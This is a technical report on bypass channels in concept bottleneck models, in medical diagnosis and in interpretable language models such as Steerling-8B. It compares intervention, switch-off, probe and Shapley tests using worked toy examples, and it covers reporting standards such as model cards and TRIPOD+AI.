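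The same test is also missing for the bypass. In the CEM formula, a score of zero doesn't remove a concept's input, because the "absent" vector remains and still depends on the patient's scan. That could explain why the AUC was 0.70 after the harshest edit, well above the 0.5 expected by chance, though the scores below 0.1 could also have contributed. A switch-off test on the vectors would show how much they contribute.

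The paper's ordinary results give stronger evidence of a bypass than the edits do. SkinCon is a set of skin photographs with 22 concepts in the version used here. When only 10% of the training images had concept labels, the models performed as follows:

| Model | AUC for concepts | AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Strict CBM | 0.505 | 0.537 |
| CEM | 0.535 | 0.707 |
| HyperCBM | 0.546 | 0.705 |

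All three models predicted the concepts at close to chance level. The strict bottleneck therefore diagnosed at close to chance level too, but the two models with vectors did much better, probably because the vectors contained information that the scores lacked. The models may still have recognised a few concepts well, even with an average concept AUC near 0.5. Leakage can also make a model better at diagnosis than at predicting concepts, without any bypass. On the placenta scans, with the same share of labels, the strict CBM had an AUC of 0.831 for severity and only 0.576 for concepts.

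Yang and colleagues could answer that each vector belongs to a named concept. Two radiologists also examined heat maps for the concepts and agreed that the highlighted regions matched the names. This supports the claim that the model uses the right parts of the image, but the maps don't show how much the diagnosis depends on the information it extracts from them.

### A score that the head never receives

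Dagnaw, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DCG-Net*, say that their model preserves "a strict concept bottleneck", but in their equations the linear head receives several hundred unnamed numbers for every concept. The network collects a vector of evidence from the image for each possible value of a concept. It passes these vectors through a graph that links related findings, then sends the results to the head.

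The displayed score comes from a separate branch that starts before the graph, and none of the equations include it as an input to the head. If a clinician changed the score, the diagnosis would stay the same. Even a CEM responds more to such a change, because its score determines how the vectors mix.

DCG-Net also displays a chart of how much each concept contributed. It calculates each contribution by multiplying the concept's relevance to the image by its predicted probability. This calculation doesn't use the head's weights, so the chart could rank a concept first even if that concept had no effect on the head's output.

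Dagnaw and colleagues report no intervention test. The head receives only vectors supervised with concept labels, but as in a CEM, this supervision leaves most of each vector unconstrained.

### What a hidden bypass can bring into the clinic

Image features depend on how the picture was taken as well as on the patient's condition. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier study in which a network rated harmless moles as more suspicious when the skin beside them had markings, which significantly increased false alarms. *Special Issue on "Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis"* summarises work by Nauta and colleagues, who found that the colour calibration charts in some ISIC skin images made a classifier's predictions unreliable. Digitally inserting charts into all the images largely solved the problem.

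Scanners can have a similar effect. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol were tested on data from another, their AUC fell by 0.05 on average. This shows that equipment changes the features enough to affect a diagnosis, though it doesn't prove that the models used the scanner as a shortcut.

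A bypass gives the head of a concept model access to the same kinds of cue. Such cues can also affect a strict bottleneck, since a pen mark might raise the "irregular border" score, but a dermatologist could see that the score was wrong and correct it. With a bypass, the diagnosis can be wrong even when every displayed score is right.

Suppose the melanoma logit is $-1+2\times(\text{border score})+z$, and a pen mark raises the bypass value $z$ from 0 to 2. A mole with a regular border has a border score of 0.2. Without the mark, its logit is −0.6 and its probability of melanoma is 0.35. With the mark, the logit is 1.4 and the probability is 0.80. The dermatologist finds nothing to correct in the border score, and even lowering it to zero leaves the probability at 0.73.

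A developer can test whether a visual cue affects the diagnosis through the bypass by inserting the same mark into many test images. If the diagnosis changes while the displayed scores stay the same, the mark must have acted through the bypass. For cues that are harder to insert, such as a hospital's scanner, the developer can train a probe to predict the hospital from the bypass values. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the developer should also run the switch-off test separately for each hospital.

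Explanations affect what doctors decide. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with the help of AI. Detailed explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI alone, or a little under half an image per doctor. The study compared having an explanation with having none, so it doesn't show whether a misleading explanation would have been as persuasive.

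*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts who saw a concept model's explanations but couldn't correct the concepts agreed with its predictions 81% of the time, 11 points above its accuracy. Experts who could make corrections agreed with its initial predictions 66% of the time, 4 points below its accuracy. Their agreement rose by almost 13 points after they made corrections, and they were more accurate than the first group. If a bypass kept the prediction the same after every correction, the benefit of correcting concepts could disappear, and a clinician might even take the unchanged diagnosis as confirmation.

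The confidence figure could add to the problem. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested AI advice on breast cancer with 28 health professionals. High confidence scores increased their trust but made them rely on the AI too much, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy. A bypass could have the same effect if it keeps the probability of melanoma at 0.90 after a dermatologist has rejected the main visible reason for it.

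Poor concept scores can also do harm when the diagnosis is right. *ReCAP* (2026) warns that a model can reach a correct diagnosis from wrongly predicted concepts, which gives a clinician false evidence for it. In an exploratory analysis of people classifying birds, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found signs that wrong concepts led users to reject correct predictions. Letting users correct the concepts may reduce this problem. A model like HyperCBM with few concept labels could have the same problem, because its diagnoses are much better than its displayed concept scores.

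These studies don't isolate the effect of a bypass on clinicians. The tests that could establish how much a bypass matters in each of the diagnostic models are mostly missing too:

| Model | What the head receives | Test reported | Most useful missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVCT (Hu and colleagues) | Image features and concept features | Stability of the concepts under disturbance, and a few example edits | Replace the image features and keep the concepts |
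| MS-Net (Dai and colleagues) | Eight named properties and two early diagnoses | Accuracy before and after refinement | Change the named properties and keep the early diagnoses |
| Two-step method, basic (Patrício and colleagues) | Concept names | Correction of all concepts | Correct the concepts without changing the vocabulary |
| Two-step method with examples (Patrício and colleagues) | Concept names and examples chosen by image similarity | Accuracy with one to eight examples | Swap the examples and keep the concept names |
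| CoPA (Dong and colleagues) | Fixed text vectors mixed by the scores, with weights from a gate whose input is unclear | Edits to one or two concepts | Copy all seven scores from another lesion |
| HyperCBM (Yang and colleagues) | Vectors computed from the image and mixed by the scores | Setting high scores to zero | Make random edits, and replace the vectors while keeping the scores |
| DCG-Net (Dagnaw and colleagues) | Vectors computed from the image | No intervention test | Rebuild the diagnoses from the displayed scores |

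## Language models that keep an uninterpreted remainder

A diagnostic model may need only a few dozen concepts, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words and word fragments, called tokens. No list of named concepts covers everything that affects this choice, so developers who add a concept layer usually also keep some unnamed features.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Guide Labs. It learned by filling in hidden tokens in about 1.35 trillion tokens of text.

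### Three parts of the hidden state

At each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden state $h$, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The output layer has a weight vector $W_y$ for every token $y$, and the token's logit is $\ell_y=h\cdot W_y$. Just before this layer, Steerling-8B splits the hidden state into three parts:

$$h=k+u+e$$

The first part, $k$, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which Guide Labs named before training and used to label the training text passage by passage. The model gives each concept a score from 0 to 1, multiplies the score by a vector learned for that concept, and adds up the results to get $k$. It computes $u$ the same way from 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels. The remainder, $e=h-k-u$, is whatever those two parts miss.

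Substituting this definition into the sum gives $k+u+(h-k-u)=h$, so the output layer receives exactly the original hidden state. This would be true even if every concept vector were random. An edit to a concept score therefore works only if the software keeps the old value of the remainder $e$, because recalculating $e$ after the edit would cancel the change.

Training therefore has to make the split meaningful. One loss rewards correct concept scores, another trains $u$ to match what the labelled concepts leave out, and a third penalises linear correlation between $k$ and $u$. Dropout on $e$ discourages the model from relying on the remainder.

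An earlier design, presented in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no remainder. It passed only $k+u$ to the output layer, and the paper described the direct path from the hidden state as removed. Adding the remainder $e$ reopens that path.

### Concept contribution

Guide Labs measures reliance on the concept layer with *concept contribution*, the share of a token's logit that comes from known and discovered concepts together, ignoring signs:

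$$\frac{|k\cdot W_y|+|u\cdot W_y|}{|k\cdot W_y|+|u\cdot W_y|+|e\cdot W_y|}$$

The reported figure is an average over predictions on text held out from training.

| Model size | Version | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Compressed vectors for discovered concepts | About 0.80 |
| 1.5 billion | Uncompressed vectors for discovered concepts | About 0.90 |
| 8 billion | After the main training run | 0.851 |
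| 8 billion | After further training on selected text | 0.876 |
| 8 billion | After training to follow instructions | 0.893 |

For the other sizes, the paper plots the values and fits curves to them. Contribution rises with computing power, but the curves level off at different values. A curve based on computing power alone approaches 1.0, while one that treats model size and amount of text separately levels off at about 0.86 and fits the data better. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the first predicted 0.915 and the second 0.844, while the measured value was 0.876. It is therefore unclear whether the remainder's share would shrink towards zero in much larger models.

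A high contribution doesn't show that the concepts determine which token the model chooses. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, with $k=(5,0)$, $u=(3,0)$ and $e=(0,1)$. The model chooses between "irregular", with output weights $(1,1)$, and "regular", with output weights $(1,-1)$.

| Token | From $k$ | From $u$ | From $e$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "irregular" | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| "regular" | 5 | 3 | −1 | 7 |

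Concept contribution is $8/9=0.89$ for both tokens, but the choice between them depends on the difference between their logits, which comes entirely from the remainder $e$. With $e$, the model gives "irregular" a probability of 0.88. Without it, both logits are 8 and the probability is 0.50.

The known concepts alone supply $5/9$, or 56%, of each logit. Even the combined share depends on how the model divides the hidden state between $k$ and $u$. Changing $k$ and $u$ to $(15,0)$ and $(-7,0)$ leaves $h$, $e$ and every prediction the same, but raises concept contribution to $22/23=0.96$, because the formula adds the magnitudes of two large numbers that mostly cancel.

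Developers could get a more useful figure by applying the decomposition to the difference between the two most likely tokens and reporting $k$, $u$ and $e$ separately, with their signs.

### Whether discovered concepts count as displayed

The published concept contribution of 0.876 combines known concepts ($k$) with discovered concepts ($u$), which start without names. The known concepts' share could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full 0.876, so a high concept contribution doesn't mean that named concepts supply most of the logit.

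In the comparison at 1.5 billion weights, compressing the vectors of the discovered concepts lowered contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the match between known concepts and their names stayed the same. Contribution fell because $u$ could hold less, so moving information from $e$ to $u$ can raise contribution without making the model more readable.

Some discovered concepts seem to have clear meanings. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports finding thousands of them after training, including concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. This is good evidence that $u$ contains recognisable patterns, but they are a small part of the 101,196 concepts.

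The evidence for the known concepts' names is stronger. In a blind test, people saw words associated with a concept and rated how well possible names fitted them. Guide Labs' machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. Separately, a language model judged whether the tokens each concept promotes match its name, and gave the 8-billion-parameter model 3.77 out of 5 after further training. Neither result covers the discovered concepts.

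Discovered concepts should therefore not count as displayed concepts. A discovered concept could count if someone named it, checked the name against new text and showed its score to users. Until then, $u$ is part of the bypass, along with $e$.

### Training without the remainder

Guide Labs tested whether the model needs the remainder $e$ by training two versions with 1.5 billion weights, one with $e$ and one without. Leaving out $e$ made concept contribution 100% by construction but lowered HellaSwag accuracy from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing among the test's four endings gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

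The version without the remainder also had a higher validation loss (prediction error on held-out text) almost from the start, and it never caught up. Guide Labs kept the remainder because the perfect contribution score didn't justify the drop in performance, and because nobody knew how that drop would grow in a larger model.

The training method may account for part of the drop in accuracy. In the standard settings, the word-prediction loss does not train the part of the network that produces discovered concepts, so without $e$, a large part of the hidden state received no direct training signal from wrong predictions. A different training method might lose less accuracy.

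*Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that removing the remainder from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than concept contribution that the remainder seldom decides those answers, because benchmark answers depend on differences between options. However, individual answers can change even when accuracy barely does, and the test left $u$ in place.

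The two experiments measure different effects, since a remainder can help a model learn but matter much less after training. If the small effect held on other tasks, Guide Labs could train with $e$ and release the model without it. But the released software still adds $e$ before the output layer, and its description on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, calls $e$ a "small correction term".

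### Steering and removing concepts

Guide Labs also tests whether users can control the model through its named concepts. To steer towards a concept, the software adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at every position still to be filled, in a chosen layer and every later one. In the main test, the model continued a fixed prompt while the software steered it towards each of 72 concepts. A language model then rated how clearly the concept appeared and how well the text read, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

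| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Main training run, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Main training run, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the concept stronger in the text than the prompt did, but the text read worse. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts failed to activate at any steering strength, and their scores stayed near zero even when the software added their vectors. Guide Labs attributes this to a lack of steering during training, so the further training included short phases that taught the model to respond to steering. In a smaller comparison, these phases raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139 but the concept rating only from 1.208 to 1.244.

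*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) found a similar trade-off with 100 concepts and 2,000 generated texts. Steering raised the concept rating from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

These results show that adding the named vectors can change the generated text in the intended direction. They are weaker evidence about what the text depends on when no vector is added, because an added vector passes through later layers and can change $k$, $u$ and $e$ together. Researchers can also steer ordinary language models that have no concept layer.

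Guide Labs' method for suppressing a concept has the same limitation. It pushes the hidden state away from the concept and also lowers the logits of tokens associated with it:

$$\ell_y\rightarrow \ell_y-s\max(0,\ v_c\cdot W_y)$$

Here $v_c$ is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, and $s$ sets the strength. The maximum prevents the method from making unrelated tokens more likely. When Guide Labs subtracted the whole effect of a concept for academic publishing, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The formula doesn't use the concept's current score, so it can suppress a word that only the remainder made likely. This makes it useful as a filter, but suppressing a word doesn't show that the model relied on the concept.

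A more informative test would set one known concept's score to zero and keep $u$ and $e$ fixed. The immediate change in each logit would then equal that concept's contribution. Nguyen describes removing a concept this way at the concept layer, with an example prompt about a landlord who won't return a deposit, but one example can't show how often removal works.

*Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports a larger test on harmful requests, in which concept control reduced the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. The method both suppressed concepts and copied the concept scores of a refusal, so the result doesn't show the effect of suppression alone. A model that refused every request would score 0%, so the test also needs a count of refusals of harmless prompts.

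### Keeping concepts out of the unnamed neurons

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents separate models for classifying and generating text, both called CB-LLM. The classifier is a strict bottleneck, so removing a concept gives clearer evidence of what its decisions depend on. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from a model that classifies customer reviews, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model labeled 79% of those reviews as complaining about prices. The rest may be labeling errors, or reviews where the "overpriced" score had responded to something else.

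In their text-generation model, Sun and colleagues added unsupervised neurons beside the concept neurons because the named concepts couldn't supply all the information needed to predict the next token. The output layer receives both sets, as in a hybrid CBM, so it could learn to get the topic of a text from the unsupervised neurons and ignore the concept neurons.

Sun and colleagues use adversarial training to try to keep concept information out of the unsupervised neurons. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from these neurons, while the neurons learn to make it assign every concept the same probability. If this succeeds, the classifier can no longer predict the concept from them, and the output layer is more likely to use the concept neurons. The classifier is discarded after training.

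To test the result, they set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, generated text, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen concept. If setting the neurons this way had no effect, the success rate would average one divided by the number of concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Rate if the setting had no effect | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
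| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 |

The improvement is large on every dataset, although the concept neurons were about equally accurate with both kinds of training. On AGNews, they identified a text's topic correctly 94.2% of the time with ordinary training and 94.4% with adversarial training. The concept neurons had much less control over the text in the ordinary model, but this could not be detected from their accuracy.

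Adversarial training had little effect on fluency, except perhaps on SST2, where perplexity rose from 59 to 116. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text.

The method removes only what a linear classifier can detect. The unsupervised neurons could still encode a topic in a nonlinear combination of their values, such as an exclusive-or. Steerling-8B's penalty on correlation between $k$ and $u$ has the same weakness. A developer could check for hidden concept information by training a new, more flexible classifier on the unsupervised neurons after the model is trained.

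Even complete separation would leave most of the text unexplained. A model with four news topics may write about sport when a user asks for it, but the unsupervised neurons must still largely determine the team, the score and the wording of each sentence.

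## One small model put through every test

Different tests of a bypass can give conflicting results for the same model. This section shows how, using an invented model with only two inputs so that readers can check every result by hand.

The head receives a displayed concept $c$, such as "irregular border", and an unnamed bypass feature $z$. Each is 0 or 1. The logit is

$$\ell=c+2z-1.5,$$

and the model predicts disease when $\ell$ is above zero. In a group of 100 patients, those with $z=1$ have the disease and those with $z=0$ do not.

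| Patients | $c$ | $z$ | Logit | Probability | Decision | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8176 | Disease | Disease |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.1824 | Healthy | Healthy |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.3775 | Healthy | Healthy |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6225 | Disease | Disease |

The model is right every time, and its decision always equals $z$. Anyone who knows the formula can see this, but a real head may have thousands of weights, so an auditor has to rely on tests.

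### Conflicting results from one head

Flipping $c$ while $z$ stays fixed never changes a decision, so a dermatologist who corrected the border score would see a different probability but the same diagnosis. The logit moves between 0.5 and 1.5 for patients with $z=1$ and between −1.5 and −0.5 for patients with $z=0$, so its sign never changes. The probability changes by 0.195 in both groups ($0.8176-0.6225$ for $z=1$ and $0.3775-0.1824$ for $z=0$).

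The switch-off test gives a much more favourable result. Half of the patients have $z=1$, so the mean of $z$ is 0.5. Replacing $z$ with this mean makes the logit $c-0.5$, so the decision follows $c$. It matches the normal decision for the 90 patients whose $c$ and $z$ are equal, so SIS is 0.90. Replacing $z$ with values from other patients also gives 0.90, because the average probability is 0.60 when $c=1$ and 0.40 when $c=0$, and the decision still follows $c$.

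Setting $z$ to zero gives a logit of $c-1.5$, which is negative for every patient. The model then classifies all 100 patients as healthy, which matches its normal decision for 50 of them, and SIS drops to 0.50. Zero is a realistic value, since half of the patients have it, but this head uses it as evidence of health.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires faithfulness tests to use only changes that the model's training supports, such as concept values within the range seen in real data. The same rule would permit $z=0$ for the bypass but might exclude the mean of 0.5, which no patient has. An auditor therefore needs to check how the head uses a replacement value, as well as whether that value occurs in real data.

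A probe trained on $c$ alone predicts disease when $c=1$ and is right for 90 of the 100 patients. No classifier could do better using only $c$, because each value of $c$ covers 45 patients with one diagnosis and 5 with the other. The model is right for all 100, so the bypass gap is 10 points.

The two-player Shapley share needs the accuracy with each combination of inputs, using the mean for whichever input is missing. With neither input, the logit is exactly zero, and either answer is right for 50 patients. Accuracy is 90% with $c$ alone, 100% with $z$ alone and 100% with both. The concept's value is

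$$\phi_C=\tfrac12(90-50)+\tfrac12(100-100)=20$$

points out of a total gain of 50, a share of 0.40.

The published CCI uses loss instead of accuracy. When missing inputs are filled with borrowed values, the average log loss is 0.693 with neither input, 0.554 with $c$, 0.328 with $z$ and 0.229 with both. The concept's value is $\tfrac12(0.693-0.554)+\tfrac12(0.328-0.229)=0.119$ out of a total loss reduction of 0.464, so its share falls to 0.26.

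*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports *permutation importance*, which is how much shuffling one input among the cases lowers a model's accuracy. Shuffling $c$ does not lower this model's accuracy, while shuffling $z$ lowers it by 50 points on average.

A developer could therefore report that 90% of decisions stay the same without the unnamed feature, while an auditor could report that the displayed concept has never changed a decision, and both reports would be true.

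### Why the concept looks important

The two inputs are correlated, so $c$ predicts the decision without causing it. In normal use, $z$ has twice the weight of $c$ and determines every decision. When a constant replaces $z$, the head's decision depends on $c$ instead, which usually gives the same result.

Testing the same head on different patients separates the two effects. With 25 patients in each of the four groups, $c$ doesn't help predict $z$. Flipping $c$ still changes no decisions, but SIS with the mean falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, and the concept's share of the accuracy gain falls from 0.40 to zero. An SIS measured at one hospital may therefore not hold at another where irregular borders and the unnamed feature occur together less often.

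The most informative patients are the ten whose $c$ and $z$ point to different diagnoses. An auditor who didn't know the formula could find them by running the head twice, once with the bypass replaced and once with the displayed scores replaced, and selecting the patients for whom the two runs disagree. The normal decision, which uses each patient's real inputs, then shows which input the model followed. In this model the decision follows $z$ in all ten cases, but if these patients were a random sample, the true share could be as low as 69%. This check is a suggestion based on the example, and none of the papers discussed here uses it.

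### Changing one weight

Raising the weight on $c$ from 1 to 2 lets the concept affect decisions:

$$\ell=2c+2z-1.5$$

The logits for the four groups, in the order of the table, become 2.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The model now predicts disease if either input is 1, which is wrong for the five patients with $c=1$ and $z=0$.

| Result | Weight on $c$ is 1 | Weight on $c$ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% |
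| Decisions changed by flipping $c$ | 0% | 50% |
| Average change in probability from flipping $c$ | 0.195 | 0.371 |
| Decisions changed by flipping $z$ | 100% | 50% |
| SIS, with $z$ at its mean | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| SIS, with $z$ at zero | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy of a probe on $c$ | 90% | 90% |
| Bypass gap | 10 points | 5 points |
| Concept's share of the gain in accuracy | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Concept's share of the reduction in loss | 0.26 | 0.42 |
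| Accuracy lost by shuffling $c$ | 0 points | 20 points |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling $z$ | 50 points | 25 points |

Flipping $c$ now changes the decision for every patient with $z=0$, but SIS with the mean rises by only 0.05. In a sample of 100 patients, the usual margin of error around an SIS of 0.90 is about 0.06, so the switch-off test could easily miss a difference that the flip test shows clearly.

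The concept's share of the gain in accuracy falls slightly, even though the concept now changes half of the decisions, up from none. The model would be right for every patient using $z$ alone, and adding $c$ introduces five mistakes, so the Shapley formula subtracts credit from the concept for its new influence. Measured by loss, the concept's share rises, because $c$ also makes the model more confident about the many patients it gets right. A share of predictive gain measures how much an input helps, so an input can strongly influence decisions and still have a small share.

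The second model also shows that a model can test well and still use a bypass. It responds to edits and has an SIS of 0.95, but flipping $z$ changes as many decisions as flipping $c$. For the ten patients whose inputs conflict, five decisions follow the concept and five follow the bypass.

### The same disagreements in published results

CEMs respond to corrections but still show a large bypass gap. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found in 2022 that correcting random concepts greatly improved the accuracy of CEMs on bird and face photographs but did little for hybrid CBMs. They argued that a CEM's decisions depend completely on its concepts. However, Saralajew and colleagues measured bypass gaps of 7 to 15 points in CEMs.

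Both results can be true, because an edit changes how a CEM mixes its vectors without removing the other information in them. Training with a procedure called RandInt also encourages CEMs to respond to edits. RandInt randomly replaces each predicted score with the true one, with a probability of 0.25 in the main experiments, and CEMs trained without it gained less from corrections. The comparison between the two results is indirect, because Saralajew and colleagues trained their own CEMs and did not test interventions.

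Tests with wrong edits support this reading. CEMs became less accurate as experimenters inserted more false values, but they tolerated a few errors better than strict bottlenecks did. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the vector for the wrong value still carries useful information about the answer. They present this as robustness to users' mistakes, but it also means that the decision depends partly on something other than the value the user entered.

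Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, found a similar pattern on CUB. A CEM gained less from true values than an ordinary CBM, and lost less from false values than a CBM trained to keep each concept's features together. Their curves come from single training runs. They take a large gain from true values and a large loss from false ones as consistent with less bypassing, but warn that this response is not a direct causal measure of leakage. The model with a weight of 2 on $c$ supports this warning.

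A model can respond strongly to corrections and still use the bypass heavily, as the second model does. Debot and Marra add that the response also depends on the architecture and on whether the edited inputs resemble the training data.

A weak response to corrections can also mislead. On the cartoon-robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues allowed up to one perfect correction per robot. This raised a CEM's accuracy from 86.4% to 93.2%. The accuracy of ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors, stayed at 87.5%. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute ProbCBM's weak response to the vectors it inserts for "present" and "absent", which it learns only to detect the concept. Correcting every concept raised the CEM's accuracy to 95.9% with perfect values, but only to 90.9% with values from experts.

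In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, CCI and permutation importance also differ on real data. On clothing pictures with an incomplete concept list, the model had a CCI of 0.80, above the paper's threshold of 0.5, yet shuffling the bypass lowered accuracy by 35 points. Shuffling the concepts lowered it by 59. With a complete list, CCI was 0.94 and shuffling the bypass lowered accuracy by only 3 points. On every dataset, the model needed more bypass dropout for the concepts to outweigh the bypass by permutation importance than by CCI.

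The argument over benign leakage is partly about which test to use. Espinosa Zarlenga emphasizes how a model responds to corrections, while Debot and Marra emphasize whether its decisions stay the same without the bypass. The first small model would do badly on one of these tests and fairly well on the other.

Tests of other kinds of explanation can also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that pick out the important parts of an input. *Sufficiency* measures whether the prediction holds when only those parts are kept, and *comprehensiveness* measures how far it falls when they are removed. They prove that these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The small model's tests disagree in a similar way, since keeping only $c$ preserves 90% of decisions but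 changing $c$ alters none. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of criterion by what the explanation is for. For a displayed concept score, that means deciding whether users will correct it, use it to predict the model's behaviour, or treat it as evidence about the patient.

### An order of testing

The order below is this report's own inference from the example and the published results. No source sets it out as a protocol.

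| Step | Question | Control | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace the inputs of the head | Can anything reach the head without passing through the displayed scores? | Keep the scores and swap every other input between patients; the output of a strict bottleneck can't change | One changed output proves a bypass; 300 random swaps with no change put the rate below about 1% |
| 2. Swap the displayed scores and keep the bypass | Do the scores change decisions while the bypass is working? | A strict bottleneck with the same concepts, whose decisions must follow the swapped scores | 385 for a margin of 5 points |
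| 3. Switch off the bypass | Would the decisions be the same without unnamed information about the patient? | A second replacement, and the agreement that a constant answer would achieve | 385 per diagnosis for 5 points |
| 4. Train a probe on the scores | Do the scores contain enough information to match the model's accuracy? | The same probe on a strict bottleneck, and a more flexible probe | About 850 for 3 points, if the model and the probe differ in correctness on 20% of cases |
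| 5. Hide the evidence | Does each score depend on the property it names? | Blurring an unrelated part and a random area | As in step 4, counting photographs |
| 6. Divide the predictive gain | How much does each source help the model to be right? | Both loss and accuracy, and several training runs | No simple formula; resample the test cases to estimate the margin |

Tracing comes first because it takes little work and because the developer can skip steps 3 and 6 if the trace is complete and finds no bypass. In that case, step 4 measures the probe's error, and step 5 still matters because a strict bottleneck can base its scores on the wrong evidence.

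The swap comes before the switch-off test because the swap leaves the bypass working, as it will be when a doctor uses the model. For the first small model, the swap would show that $c$ changes no decisions, and an SIS of 0.90 could not overturn that finding. If the swap changes decisions, the developer still needs step 3, since the bypass may influence them just as much.

Swaps can create unusual inputs. Flipping $c$ gives 90 of the 100 patients a combination that only 10 patients have naturally. The developer should record how common the swapped combinations are in real data and report results separately for common and rare combinations.

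The sample sizes for steps 2 and 3 come from the usual 95% margin for a percentage. In the worst case, a margin of $\epsilon$ requires

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.25}{\epsilon^2}$$

independent cases, which is 385 for 5 points and 1,068 for 3 points. Hoeffding's inequality, which is more cautious, requires 738 and 2,050. If only 5% of patients have melanoma, a random sample would need about 7,700 patients to include 385 melanomas, so it is more practical to sample each diagnosis separately. A developer who also wants to examine the patients whose scores and bypass conflict needs about 100 of them for a margin of 10 points. If one patient in ten is such a case, as in the example, that takes about 1,000 patients.

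Steps 4 and 5 compare two results on the same cases, so only the cases where the results differ add to the uncertainty. If $d$ is the share of such cases, $n\approx1.96^2\,d/\epsilon^2$ cases are enough. For the probe, $d$ is the share of cases that only one of the model and the probe gets right. For hidden evidence, it is the share where the decision changes in only one of two tests, blurring the relevant part or blurring the control area. Several concepts tested on one photograph don't count as independent cases.

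Dividing the predictive gain comes last because its result is the hardest to connect to any single decision. It is most useful for comparing versions of a model during development, using the same replacements and performance measure throughout.

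## What to document when a model has a bypass

A hospital choosing a diagnostic model is unlikely to trace the head's inputs or run a switch-off test, so it relies on the developer's documentation. A developer could follow most existing documentation rules without telling users that the model has a bypass.

### What existing rules cover

Many developers publish a model card, a summary of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format, mainly so that developers would report a model's results separately for different groups of people. A developer could describe a bypass in the first of the card's nine sections, which covers the type of model and its features. But the paper's two example cards each describe the architecture in a few words, such as "Convolutional Neural Network", and methods for interpreting the model are optional.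 Cards are also voluntary, and Mitchell and colleagues don't expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

Medical researchers have a more demanding checklist, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), with 27 items to report when they develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model. It replaces a 2015 version. Under item 9b, authors should define all predictors clearly, and the glossary gives "input" and "feature" as other words for a predictor. If that includes the inputs of the head, authors have to mention every unnamed number the head receives. But they could also treat the photograph as the only predictor and leave those numbers out. Under item 22, authors should give details of the full model so that other people can run and evaluate it. Publishing the code would reveal a bypass, but authors can also satisfy this item with an application programming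 interface (API), which lets outsiders submit photographs and receive diagnoses without seeing how the model works.

Studies of medical images can also use CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging. *Tasks for artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* reports that it had 42 criteria when it appeared in 2020, while *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network* gives the number as 44. It covers model architecture and training methods, among other details, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. A full description of the architecture would let a technical reader find a bypass, but not judge how much the trained model uses it.

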